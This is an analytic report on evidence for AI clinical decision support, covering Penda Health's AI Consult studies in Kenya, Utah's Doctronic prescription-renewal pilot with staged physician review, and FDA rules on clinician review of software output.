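To count errors, 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. They didn't know the study involved an AI tool. They scored each visit from 1 to 5 on history-taking, tests, diagnosis and treatment, and a score of 1 or 2 meant a clinically meaningful error. The main results cover the period from 1 March, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool. The error rates below are calculated from the reductions that Korom and colleagues report.

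| Type of error | Visits with an error, without the tool | With the tool | Difference | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | about 28% | about 19% | 8.8 points | 32% |
| Tests | about 35% | about 31% | 3.6 points | 10% |
| Diagnosis | about 35% | about 29% | 5.5 points | 16% |
| Treatment | about 57% | about 50% | 7.2 points | 13% |

The tool prevented a diagnostic error in about one in 18 visits and a treatment error in about one in 14, but half of all visits still had a treatment error.

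In the first section's terms, the clinician now makes the errors and the AI helps to catch them. The 16% is net of any errors that the tool introduced. If it led clinicians to change 2% of their correct diagnoses to wrong ones, they would have had to correct about 20% of their wrong diagnoses to get the same result. That catch rate is low, but at these rates the tool would reduce errors wherever clinicians got more than about 9% of diagnoses wrong. Physicians with lower error rates might gain less.

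When two physicians scored the same visit, they often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Their kappa was only 0.22 to 0.29, not far above the 0 expected by chance. Random disagreement tends to hide differences between groups, so it doesn't explain the improvement, but it is a reason to doubt that half of Penda's treatment plans were really wrong.

A more serious problem is that the physicians saw only the notes. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. If two clinicians both asked how long a child had been coughing but only one wrote down the answer, the other would look careless. History-taking improved most, as one would expect if some of the gain came from better documentation. Documentation is a weaker explanation for the treatment results, because removing a needless antibiotic changes what the patient takes.

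OpenAI funded the study, advised on the tool's further development, selected the physicians who judged the notes, and took part in the analysis and the writing. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI, and the tool ran on its model. Keeping the physicians who judged the notes unaware of the tool reduced the scope for bias. The team published its analysis code, but privacy rules prevented it from releasing the patient data. An independent trial would still be more convincing.

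### Ignored alerts and two deaths

For the first month, the alerts seemed to make little difference. Clinicians with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same share as clinicians who couldn't see the alerts. OpenAI says many clinicians with the tool didn't realise how important a red alert was. The system had also become slow, so advice arrived late. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect his medicines, when it was awkward to change a plan they had already explained.

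Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Penda's managers coached clinicians to write notes during the visit, and respected colleagues at each clinic explained what the tool was good and bad at. Each clinician also saw her own rate of unresolved red alerts and how it compared with her colleagues' rates. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it. The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month (95% CI −3.0% to 11.1%) and 12.7% afterwards (6.8% to 18.3%). Penda made these changes at nearly the same time, so the study can't separate the effect of faster software from that of coaching.

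If managers rank clinicians by unresolved alerts, clinicians have a reason to follow advice they disagree with, which adds to automation bias. A clinician may leave an alert unresolved because she has considered the advice and found it wrong. The physicians found no clinically meaningful error in about 32% of treatments left with a red signal. A clinic could avoid this pressure by having a physician review a sample of the unresolved alerts before it ranks anyone.

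Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven about patients in the group with the tool and five about patients in the other group. One patient died in each group. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a clinician in the group without the tool. The tool was running in the background and had produced several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the clinician couldn't see them. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after seeing a clinician who had the tool. It had recommended oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but red alerts didn't reliably appear on the screen in the first weeks, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

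Korom and colleagues judged both deaths potentially preventable, but they did so with hindsight. A clinician has to pick out the alert that matters without knowing how the case will end. At the start of the study, nearly half of all visits triggered a red alert at the first check, and almost all of those patients survived.

### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of whether patients benefit. From April to July 2025, 9,691 patients enrolled at 16 Penda clinics. The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with the tool and 51 to work without it, and each patient belonged to the group of the officer who treated them. This design is called a cluster-randomised trial because it randomises clinicians, each of whom treats a cluster of patients.

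Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Neither they nor the patients knew who had used the tool. Treatment failure meant that within 14 days the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Six Kenyan family physicians decided which events counted. The analysis included 9,347 patients.

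| Outcome | With the tool | Without the tool | Adjusted odds ratio (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Hospitalisation or death | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |
| Better-rated diagnosis in the notes | – | – | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Better-rated treatment plan in the notes | – | – | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |

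A ratio below 1 favours the tool for the first two outcomes, while a ratio above 1 favours it for the ratings, which come from a sample of 2,000 visits.

Slightly more patients had a treatment failure with the tool than without it, but the adjusted ratio, which corrects for differences between clinics and clinicians, suggests that the tool reduced failures. Both can be true because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, officers with the tool saw 1,088 patients and officers without it saw 401, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. As a hypothetical example, suppose the tool cuts failures from 4% to 3% at a clinic where 1,000 patients are treated with it and 400 without it, and from 1% to 0.75% at a clinic where 400 are treated with it and 1,000 without it. The tool reduces failures by a quarter at each clinic, but the combined failure rate is 2.4% with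 it and 1.9% without it, because most of the patients treated with the tool attended the clinic with the higher failure rate.

Michigan Public describes the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The 23% is a decrease in the adjusted odds of failure, and the number of failures didn't fall. The confidence interval runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so a halving of failures is unlikely, but the result is compatible with a useful benefit, no effect or a small harm.

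This trial was more independent of OpenAI than the earlier study. The Gates Foundation paid for it. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for building the tool, but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

### Why better decisions did not show in outcomes

The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. The researchers designed it to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. Under the trial's assumptions about clustering, if the tool cut failures by a quarter, from 2% to 1.5%, a trial would need about 32,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and one with 9,347 would have only about a one in three chance. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told the public radio network NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

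Most errors also don't lead to a treatment failure within two weeks. In the 2025 study, the tool prevented treatment errors in 7.2% of visits. The failure rate would fall by a full percentage point only if about one in seven of those errors would otherwise have caused a failure. If only one in 50 would have, the rate would fall from 2.0% to about 1.9%, too small a change for a trial of this size to detect.

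One in 50 isn't implausible, because many of these patients get better whatever the clinician does. Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, makes this point in NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). A child with a cold recovers with or without an antibiotic. Other benefits take longer than 14 days to appear. In the 2025 study, a red alert led a clinician to add iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis of a vomiting two-year-old. Treating the anaemia could help the child for years without affecting whether he returned to the clinic within 14 days.

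Korom and colleagues found that patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care outside Penda (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Patients apparently judged their care partly by whether they got the medicines they wanted. If the tool stops a clinician from prescribing a needless antibiotic, a dissatisfied patient may go elsewhere, which can make the better decision look like a failure.

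Clinicians also followed much of the advice only in part. The six physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases. Clinicians fully followed 19.5% of the alerts, partly followed 57.3% and ignored 23.2%. The physicians thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Because only 23.2% of alerts were ignored, most of the unjustified responses came from clinicians who had followed at least some of the advice. Penda offered no extra incentives to use the tool during the trial, unlike in the earlier study.

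The trial may also have understated the tool's effect because the comparison group had learned from it. Clinicians in both groups worked in the same buildings and could exchange ideas. Many in the comparison group had probably used the tool's previous version, which was available throughout Penda in 2024.

The tool may also have improved the notes more than the care. Clinicians could copy its suggestions into the record, and the physicians who rated diagnoses and treatment plans relied on that record. When the researchers looked at specific decisions, they found few differences. Of patients with a temperature of at least 38°C, 76% got antibiotics with the tool and 79% without it. Clinicians with the tool were no more likely to diagnose high blood pressure or to start treating it. Some of these comparisons involve only a few hundred patients, so they don't rule out an improvement, but they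 are a reason not to treat the better ratings as proof of better care.

Failures are rare and only weakly linked to errors, which is enough to explain the result even if the tool works, but doesn't show that it works. Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe in their summary, but acknowledge that the trial was not designed to detect rare harms or to establish that care with the tool is as safe as care without it.

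### Deciding before the AI responds

AI Consult gives less opportunity for automation bias than a tool that proposes a diagnosis at the start, because the clinician writes her own diagnosis before the model reviews it. If she gets an alert, she can examine the patient again while the patient is still there. Without an alert, her decision stands. A wrong alert does harm only if she abandons her decision because of it.

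This order may also make clinicians resist good advice, as in the experiments on diagnosing first. The many unresolved alerts at Penda fit that pattern, although slow software and late note-taking also contributed. Neither Penda study compared this order with one in which the AI goes first, so they can't show how much automation bias it prevents.

The AI also comments during the consultation, on the clinician's notes before she chooses a diagnosis and on the diagnosis before she chooses a treatment. An early alert that mentions pneumonia could influence the rest of the consultation.

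Over several months, clinicians might also start to rely on the tool to catch what they miss. The 2025 study found no sign of this. The share of visits that triggered a red alert at the first check fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 45% to 50% among those without it. Korom and colleagues take this as evidence that clinicians learned from the alerts. The clinicians may also have learned to write notes that the model wouldn't flag. Eleven weeks is also a short time to look for a loss of skill.

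Penda could lose the advantage of having the AI check the clinician if it gave the AI more to do. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford professor who was not involved in the trial, suggests that such a tool could draft the clinician's notes to save her time. She would then be reviewing the AI's work, and would face the same problems as physicians who check drafted messages.

### False alerts and alert fatigue

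Alert fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to warnings after seeing too many that are wrong or unimportant. Even at the lower rate of 35%, a clinical officer who saw 40 patients a day would get a red alert at the first check in about 14 of those visits. If most of the alerts seem trivial, she may dismiss an alert about a dying infant just as quickly.

Penda's developers found several causes of needless alerts. The tool flagged missing blood pressure readings for children, though Penda doesn't routinely take them. In testing, acknowledging one red alert could trigger another before the clinician had finished typing. The developers fixed both problems and stopped showing red alerts for many gaps in the patient's history. Clinicians still complained of unnecessary alerts. One reported getting a red alert for prescribing an injection even after documenting that the patient was vomiting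 and couldn't keep medicine down.

Although 91.8% of red alerts gave safe and appropriate advice, some of that advice may have been too minor to justify interrupting a busy clinician. Njeri says that the recommendations help her about half the time and that the rest are seldom wrong. Responding to alerts can also take time. The median visit in the 2025 study lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. Over Penda's 400,000 visits a year, the difference would come to about 23,000 hours. The later trial found a median of 11 minutes in both groups, so the added time may be much smaller.

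*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined the tool's previous version, which gave advice only when the clinician pressed a button. Physicians found potentially harmful advice in 115 of 1,469 consultations from 2024 (7.8%). Some of the model's other mistakes came from misread abbreviations. For example, it took "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", to mean female genital circumcision.

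Clinicians adopted at least part of the harmful advice in 67 of the 115 cases (58%), compared with only 22% for beneficial advice. This gap may not be due to automation bias, even though it looks like strong evidence of it. When the researchers re-examined the most serious cases, they found many in which the model's advice supported a mistake already in the clinician's notes. Clinicians could "adopt" that advice without changing anything, whereas following good advice usually meant admitting an error and correcting it. The researchers found no patient who came to harm from the harmful advice.

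### Errors that both miss

An AI that approves a clinician's mistake gives her a reason not to reconsider it. In the 2025 study, the physicians found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits where the final signal for diagnosis was green, and a treatment error in 33.6% of visits where the final signal for treatment was green. After a red signal, the rates were much higher, at 46.2% and 68.1%, so the colours were informative about diagnosis and treatment. They were almost uninformative about tests, where the error rate was about 30% whatever the colour. Some of these apparent errors reflect disagreement among the physicians, but a green signal doesn't mean that the care was right.

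Three of the safety reports from the group with the tool involved mistakes it failed to prevent. One clinician misdiagnosed a child with a peptic ulcer, another prescribed an unsuitable drug in early pregnancy, and a third overlooked a positive test for the stomach bacterium *H. pylori*.

The clinician and the AI can miss the same error because both depend on what the clinician asked and wrote down. As with g-AMIE's transcripts, the record won't show a symptom that nobody asked about. The AI can still flag the missing question, but Penda deliberately made it less strict about incomplete histories because clinicians were getting too many alerts, so more missing questions go unflagged.

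The model also reads the clinician's diagnosis before judging it, which may bias it toward agreeing. A developer could have the model first make its own diagnosis from the history and test results, then show an alert only if the two diagnoses would lead to different treatment.

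## Utah's staged removal of physician review from prescription renewals

Utah is testing the reverse of the arrangement at Penda, where clinicians make the decisions and an AI checks them. In Utah, an AI made by the company Doctronic decides whether to renew a patient's prescription, and a physician checks the decision. The state plans to withdraw most of this check in stages if the AI proves safe. The pilot is the first state-approved programme of its kind in the US, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). A 2024 law allows Utah to suspend certain rules for a company while the company tests an AI product, an arrangement known as a regulatory sandbox.

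### What the AI asks and checks

The pilot's rules are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the word "draft" in the title, the parties signed the agreement in October 2025. It lasts 12 months and allows one extension of up to 12 more.

A patient running out of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, for example, creates an account, proves his identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The AI checks that the prescription is his and looks up his record in Surescripts, a network that tracks which medicines pharmacies have dispensed. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, a physician takes over.

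Otherwise the AI interviews him. It asks why he takes the drug, whether it is working and whether he has noticed side effects or new symptoms. It also asks about allergies, other medicines, recent changes in his health and any laboratory tests he was due. If his answers fit clinical guidelines, the AI recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. If the case is complex or his answers conflict, it refers his case to a physician. He can also ask for a physician, and so can the pharmacist, who sees that the renewal came from an AI. The pharmacist can also take his blood pressure, which the AI can't do (Drug Topics, 2026).

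The AI may not start a new drug or change a dose. The agreement lists 192 drugs and excludes controlled substances, and Doctronic also left out injectables. The list includes vitamin E and melatonin. It also includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots but can cause dangerous bleeding, and flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms but can also cause them.

### The three phases

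| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

In Utah's pilot, physicians first review renewals before release. They then move to reviewing them after release, at first every case and later only a sample. Even in the later phases, each renewal can carry the name of a physician who has never dealt with the patient.

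News reports disagree with the signed agreement about phase one. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes physicians reviewing the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, and Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) gives a similar account. The agreement requires review for the first 250 patients in total, though the state can amend the plan in writing. The drug list has nine classes, so a separate count for each would require 2,250 reviews.

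The agreement lists several measures for judging each phase, including how often the AI approves requests and how often physicians agree with it, but sets no required level for any of them. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) states that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before phase two can begin, which leaves officials to decide what counts as safe.

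So far Utah has been slow to reduce the physicians' role. In October 2026, nine months after the launch, the Hungarian news site Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that a physician still had to approve every renewal. Doctronic's founders had told Fortune (2026) that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year. Either far fewer patients have used it, or the state has kept the pilot in phase one well beyond 250 patients.

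### The results published in May 2026

The state published results from the first five months in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, based on the information it had gathered. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and physicians judged 69% of these escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious. Multiplying these figures gives the shares of all requests:

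| AI's decision | Physician's opinion | Share of all requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 65.5% |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 6.5% |
| Escalate | Agreed | 19.3% |
| Escalate | Overly cautious | 8.7% |

The physicians agreed with the AI in about 85% of all cases. An AI that approved every request would have matched them in about 74%, so Doctronic's system does more than approve whatever patients ask for. The kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was about 0.61.

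Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the sample as small, but neither it nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of cases, so the precision of the percentages they report is unknown. If there were 250 requests, the AI would have recommended 180 renewals, and the 95% interval for the physicians' agreement would be about 86% to 94%. With 50 requests, the interval would be about 78% to 97%.

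A second physician reviewed the recommendations that the first had questioned and usually agreed with the AI, so at least one of the two supported 97% of the AI's recommended renewals. But this procedure could only raise the agreement rate, because the second physician apparently didn't review the renewals that the first had approved. If the second physician had independently questioned 9% of those too, both physicians would have supported only about 83% of the AI's recommendations.

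If the pattern in these figures held in phase two and 1,000 patients each made one request, about 65 would be sent a renewal that a physician later thought needed more information. In about 22 of these cases, neither of two physicians would have approved the renewal without that information. A missing test result doesn't mean that the drug would cause harm, and a physician who reads the case soon afterwards could still call the patient, who may already have started the new supply.

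### Why agreement is not the same as safety

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, so they were assessing their employer's product. They also knew the AI had recommended renewal, which exposed them to automation bias.

Even impartial physicians can agree with an AI and be wrong. Suppose the man on lisinopril has developed kidney disease but feels well. He tells the AI that nothing has changed, and it recommends a renewal. The physician reads the same answers and approves the renewal, so the case counts as agreement. Lisinopril may still be the right drug, but he has missed blood tests he needs, and neither the AI nor the physician knows it. Like the physicians who signed off on g-AMIE's consultations, this physician depends on what the AI found out.

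The state had some evidence on how serious the AI's mistakes were. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that Doctronic had rated none of the disagreements between its AI and physicians above "minor-to-moderate risk". These ratings cover only errors that the physicians noticed.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the state's Medical Licensing Board, also reports that physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That suggests the AI's decisions are within the range of ordinary practice. However, an AI could match this rate and still be more dangerous if physicians mostly disagreed with each other about harmless cases while the AI occasionally renewed a drug that was making someone ill.

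The evidence from before the launch was even weaker. Doctronic had compared its AI with clinicians in 500 urgent care consultations and found that their treatment plans matched in 99.2% of cases. Both founders co-wrote the study. A state spokeswoman quoted by Axios described the figure as agreement on prescription recommendations, but choosing a treatment for a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether an old prescription is still safe. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the pilot began. The state's best reply is that phase one collects those data while a physician approves every case, but this assumes that the physicians catch the AI's errors, which the agreement rate doesn't show.

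Doctronic could test this by planting requests from fictitious patients, much as a clinic can plant errors in drafted replies. One patient on apixaban might mention black stools. The results would help the state estimate what it would lose by removing physician review.

### What 250 patients can show

Suppose none of the first 250 patients had been seriously harmed. By the rule of three, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 3/250, or 1.2%. At that rate, 240 of 20,000 patients would be seriously harmed. If another 1,000 patients in phase two also had no serious harm, the upper limit would fall to 0.24%, or 48 of 20,000 patients.

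After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but some could have occurred without being reported. Doctronic must report harms "of which Participant becomes aware", and a patient whose dose has slowly become wrong may not fall ill for months.

If 250 patients were spread evenly over 192 drugs, there would be about 1.3 patients per drug. In practice, common drugs such as lisinopril would account for many of the requests, and some others might get none. The state would need 250 patients per drug, or 48,000 renewals in total, to establish a 1.2% upper limit for each drug separately.

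The drugs don't all need separate testing, which would be excessive for vitamin E. If the AI misreads labels or fails to ask about other medicines, the error could occur with any drug. Other errors are specific to a class, such as failing to ask about bleeding before renewing an anticoagulant. The agreement puts five drugs in the class that includes anticoagulants, so a count of 250 for that class alone would give 50 patients per drug on average. The rule described in the news reports would have been better than the one Utah signed.

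In phase three, physicians would be slow to uncover a rare problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI handles 1,000 renewals a month and that five of them are dangerous. If physicians review 10% of renewals and recognise 30% of the dangerous ones they see, they have a 14% chance of finding one each month. On average, they would find the first after about seven months, by which time about 35 patients would have received a dangerous renewal. If they review only 5%, it would take about 14 months, and about 70 patients would have received one. Doctronic also plans to have an LLM check every interaction, which might find problems sooner, but only if it doesn't miss the same errors as the first AI.

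### The state's case and the missing health records

Supporters of the pilot point out that patients are also harmed when they can't renew a prescription. In a memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) cites estimates that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. New patients may wait weeks or months for an appointment. Doctronic's founders say a renewal usually takes less than half an hour, and Becker's Hospital Review reports a fee of $4.

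If the man on lisinopril would otherwise go without it for a month, a quick renewal could well be safer than a careful one that comes too late. But the figure of 125,000 includes people who can't afford their medicines, forget them or dislike the side effects, and a faster renewal does little to help them. The state acknowledged in its three-month update that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

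The memorandum mainly addresses whether the AI should have to check a patient's health record. Surescripts shows which medicines the patient has collected. A full record might also show failing kidneys, very low blood pressure, a pregnancy or a note that another doctor has stopped the drug. The state argues that conventional renewals often happen without this information too. Telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients they have never met, busy clinics approve requests with little individual review, and pharmacists in Utah can dispense an emergency refill without asking a physician.

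These comparisons make it harder to insist that an AI meet a standard that many clinics don't. But they are not a complete defence, according to the memorandum itself. Pharmacists and emergency doctors meet the patient, and old records are most useful in long-term treatment. An emergency refill is also meant to cover a gap, while Doctronic's patients may renew several times before they see a clinician.

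The state considered three options. It could require Doctronic to obtain the patient's record or arrange a free video appointment, encourage patients to accept one of these but let them decline, or change nothing. It recommended the second option, under which patients who declined would give a reason.

One of its arguments for this choice was that a physician already reviews every renewal in phase one. That is a poor reason for a lasting rule, because the pilot is meant to test whether the state can withdraw this review. The physician also can't see the missing results, so her review is a weak substitute for the record.

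Another argument was that the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the same memorandum proposes requiring recent laboratory results for people taking apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, and a blood test around the first refill of the diuretic chlorthalidone. The list also includes metformin and levothyroxine, and the memorandum mentions kidney tests for metformin and thyroid tests as advantages of having a full record.

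The proposed restrictions are more convincing than the general argument. For the three drugs that affect clotting, the AI would have to ask about bleeding, recent painkiller use and planned surgery before each refill, and any "yes" would send the case to a physician. The first refill would last 30 days, and patients would need to see a physician after about 90 days. The memorandum also proposed removing flecainide. By November, the state had dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

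### The objections of physicians

On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members had learned about the agreement only after the system was in use. They argued that each refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust the dose if necessary, and look for side effects and interactions. They warned that patients who keep renewing without this review may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) later supported the board's call.

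The state refused the next day because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. This addressed the immediate concern but not the concern about later phases, when most patients would get renewals that no physician had reviewed. Officials and the Board have since formed a working group.

The Board's and the state's descriptions can both be accurate, since the Board describes how a careful physician handles a renewal and the state describes how busy physicians often do. Knowing how often ordinary renewals harm patients would help decide between their positions, but according to the memorandum, national data are limited even on how closely clinicians review renewals. The Board's concern about outdated treatment is strongest for patients who feel well and rarely see a doctor, who are also among the most likely to find an online renewal convenient. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports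 that Doctronic doesn't alert the original prescriber to a renewal and leaves that to the patient, though other clinicians can find the renewal through Surescripts.

John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association (AMA), warned that AI used "without physician input" poses serious risks to patients and physicians. Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* also quotes Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, who gives the example of a patient who comes in for a renewal and mentions a headache or a rash. A clinician then has to judge whether the drug is causing it. Doctronic's AI asks about symptoms and is supposed to escalate worrying answers, but it relies on patients to describe their symptoms well, which many participants in the Oxford trial failed to do.

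Another worry is that people with addictions could manipulate the system to get drugs. An outside security test found possible weaknesses to deliberate misuse. The ban on controlled substances limits the harm, but the list of drugs the system can renew includes a headache medicine with butalbital, a barbiturate that can be habit-forming.

### Accountability and scope creep

Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, raises the concern in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) that the contract doesn't make clear how far Doctronic is accountable if the AI's errors injure patients. She told Marketplace (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026) that courts haven't settled the question, mostly because nobody has brought it to them. Doctronic has malpractice insurance for its AI, but the company's terms of service stated that it "cannot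 be held liable for medical malpractice". The state's memorandum proposed deleting that clause.

Mello's second concern is scope creep, in which a company gradually changes or extends an approved tool without the scrutiny the original received. She has some influence over how Utah responds, as a listed member of the state's advisory group on healthcare AI.

Scope creep can begin with a small adjustment. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests after physicians called some escalations overly cautious. If this led the AI to approve 80% of the overly cautious escalations and, by mistake, 10% of the appropriate ones, about 69 more patients per 1,000 requests would get a renewal without needless delay. About 19 more would get one that a physician would have questioned, and in phase three nobody would read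 most of those cases.

After a substantial change to the AI, the earlier reviews would also no longer describe the system in use, so the company would need a new run of physician approvals to show that the AI is still as safe as before. A benchmark for the share of requests that the AI approves makes a new run more important, because a company can improve that figure by making its system less cautious.

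Doctronic also wants to extend the list of drugs, and its founders have mentioned injectable diabetes and weight-loss drugs. They have also mentioned letting the AI write new prescriptions in low-risk cases, such as for antibiotics, if the pilot goes well. The case for letting an AI renew a drug is that a clinician has already chosen it for this patient. That doesn't apply to a new prescription, so good results with renewals would be weak evidence that the AI could write new prescriptions safely.

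### Newer pilots and the FDA

In October 2026, Utah allowed another company, Nolla Health, to let its AI issue new prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels after analysing photos of a patient's face. HealthDay reports that a physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before release and for the next 400 in weekly batches after release. After those 500 patients, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions each month.

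If none of Nolla's 100 patients were seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 3%, compared with 1.2% for Doctronic's 250 patients. But with only eight drugs, Nolla would have an average of about 12 patients per drug instead of 1.3, and a cream that causes redness is much less dangerous than an anticoagulant. Nolla also met the Medical Licensing Board before the launch, and a physician chosen by the Board will oversee the reviews. Whyte still doubts that AI tools practising medicine on their own can meet the standards required of humans.

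Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes two other new pilots. August AI will renew existing prescriptions, as Doctronic does, and Expect Fitness will plan exercises for women with pelvic floor problems. Both start with clinicians reviewing the AI's work. An earlier renewal pilot, run by Legion Health, was already under way in the spring. The state has asked the Medical Licensing Board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals.

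Other states could follow Utah. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026) lists active sandboxes in Arizona, Delaware and Texas, and Doctronic has held talks with officials in Arizona, Texas and Missouri. States can't count on the FDA to examine the system. The agency said in January that the matter was outside its purview, and by July it had signalled that it didn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). An FDA spokesperson told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the agency hadn't authorised any AI chatbots.

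Utah has started an independent review of Doctronic's data. Outside physicians could check whether the company's reviewers were too lenient, and the AI's recommendation wouldn't influence them if they saw each patient's answers without it. Finding the errors that everyone missed would require getting some patients' full health records and following those patients for several months. Another state would learn more from such a study than from the agreement rate.

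## Laws that rely on clinician review, and who is liable

Utah had to waive some of its rules before an AI could renew prescriptions with less and less physician review. Many other laws set looser requirements for software or clinics when a clinician checks the output. Three of these laws, from the US, California and the EU, would treat a clinician's hasty approval of the same output differently.

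Suppose a man who takes verapamil, a blood pressure drug, catches Covid-19. He asks his physician through the patient portal whether he can take the Paxlovid that an urgent care clinic has prescribed. An LLM drafts a reply that wrongly says the two drugs don't interact. One ingredient of Paxlovid slows the breakdown of verapamil, so his blood pressure could fall dangerously. His physician looks at his message and the draft for ten seconds, then sends the reply. The two texts total 150 words, and at 240 words a minute she had time to read about 40 of them.

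The patient is invented, but *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT made this mistake.

### The FDA's criterion of independent review

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some clinical decision software from the legal definition of a medical device, so the FDA's device rules don't apply to it. To qualify, software must meet all four criteria in the table. The examples come from the FDA's January 2026 guidance, which explains how the agency interprets the criteria but isn't legally binding.

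| The software must | Example that fails |
|---|---|
| Not process medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or sensors | A program that finds an irregular rhythm in a heart tracing |
| Display or analyse medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or guidelines | A program that suggests treatments from a file of the patient's genetic variants |
| Support a health professional's decision without replacing or directing it | A program that calculates insulin doses for a patient |
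| Let the professional independently review the basis of its recommendations | A program that ranks depression treatments but doesn't supply the full studies behind the ranking |

The FDA recommends that developers who want to meet the fourth criterion tell professionals what data the software uses, how they built and tested it, and which of the patient's data are missing. In one example, a program trained on 100,000 cases suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The program is still a device because the professional can't see which information it used or what influenced its advice.

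The FDA doesn't consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because urgency leaves little time for independent review and increases automation bias. A program that raises a sepsis alarm therefore remains a device. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA's 2022 guidance placed this limit under the third criterion, and moving it didn't change the agency's overall approach. The FDA still hasn't said when a decision counts as time-critical.

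This limit concerns how urgent the decision is, not how many messages the doctor has waiting. The FDA assumes in its examples of exempt software that the professional has "sufficient time and training", but its guidance doesn't require anyone to check whether clinics provide that time.

Whether the tool that drafted the Paxlovid reply is exempt depends on how its developer built it. The FDA's examples of exempt functions include warnings about drug interactions and help with assembling discharge papers, so a drafting tool could plausibly qualify. The case for exemption would be good if the tool displayed the man's medicines and a source for its answer beside the draft, but poor if it supplied only the finished text. The physician's ten-second review would not affect whether the tool is exempt, because the criterion concerns what the developer intends the software to make possible.

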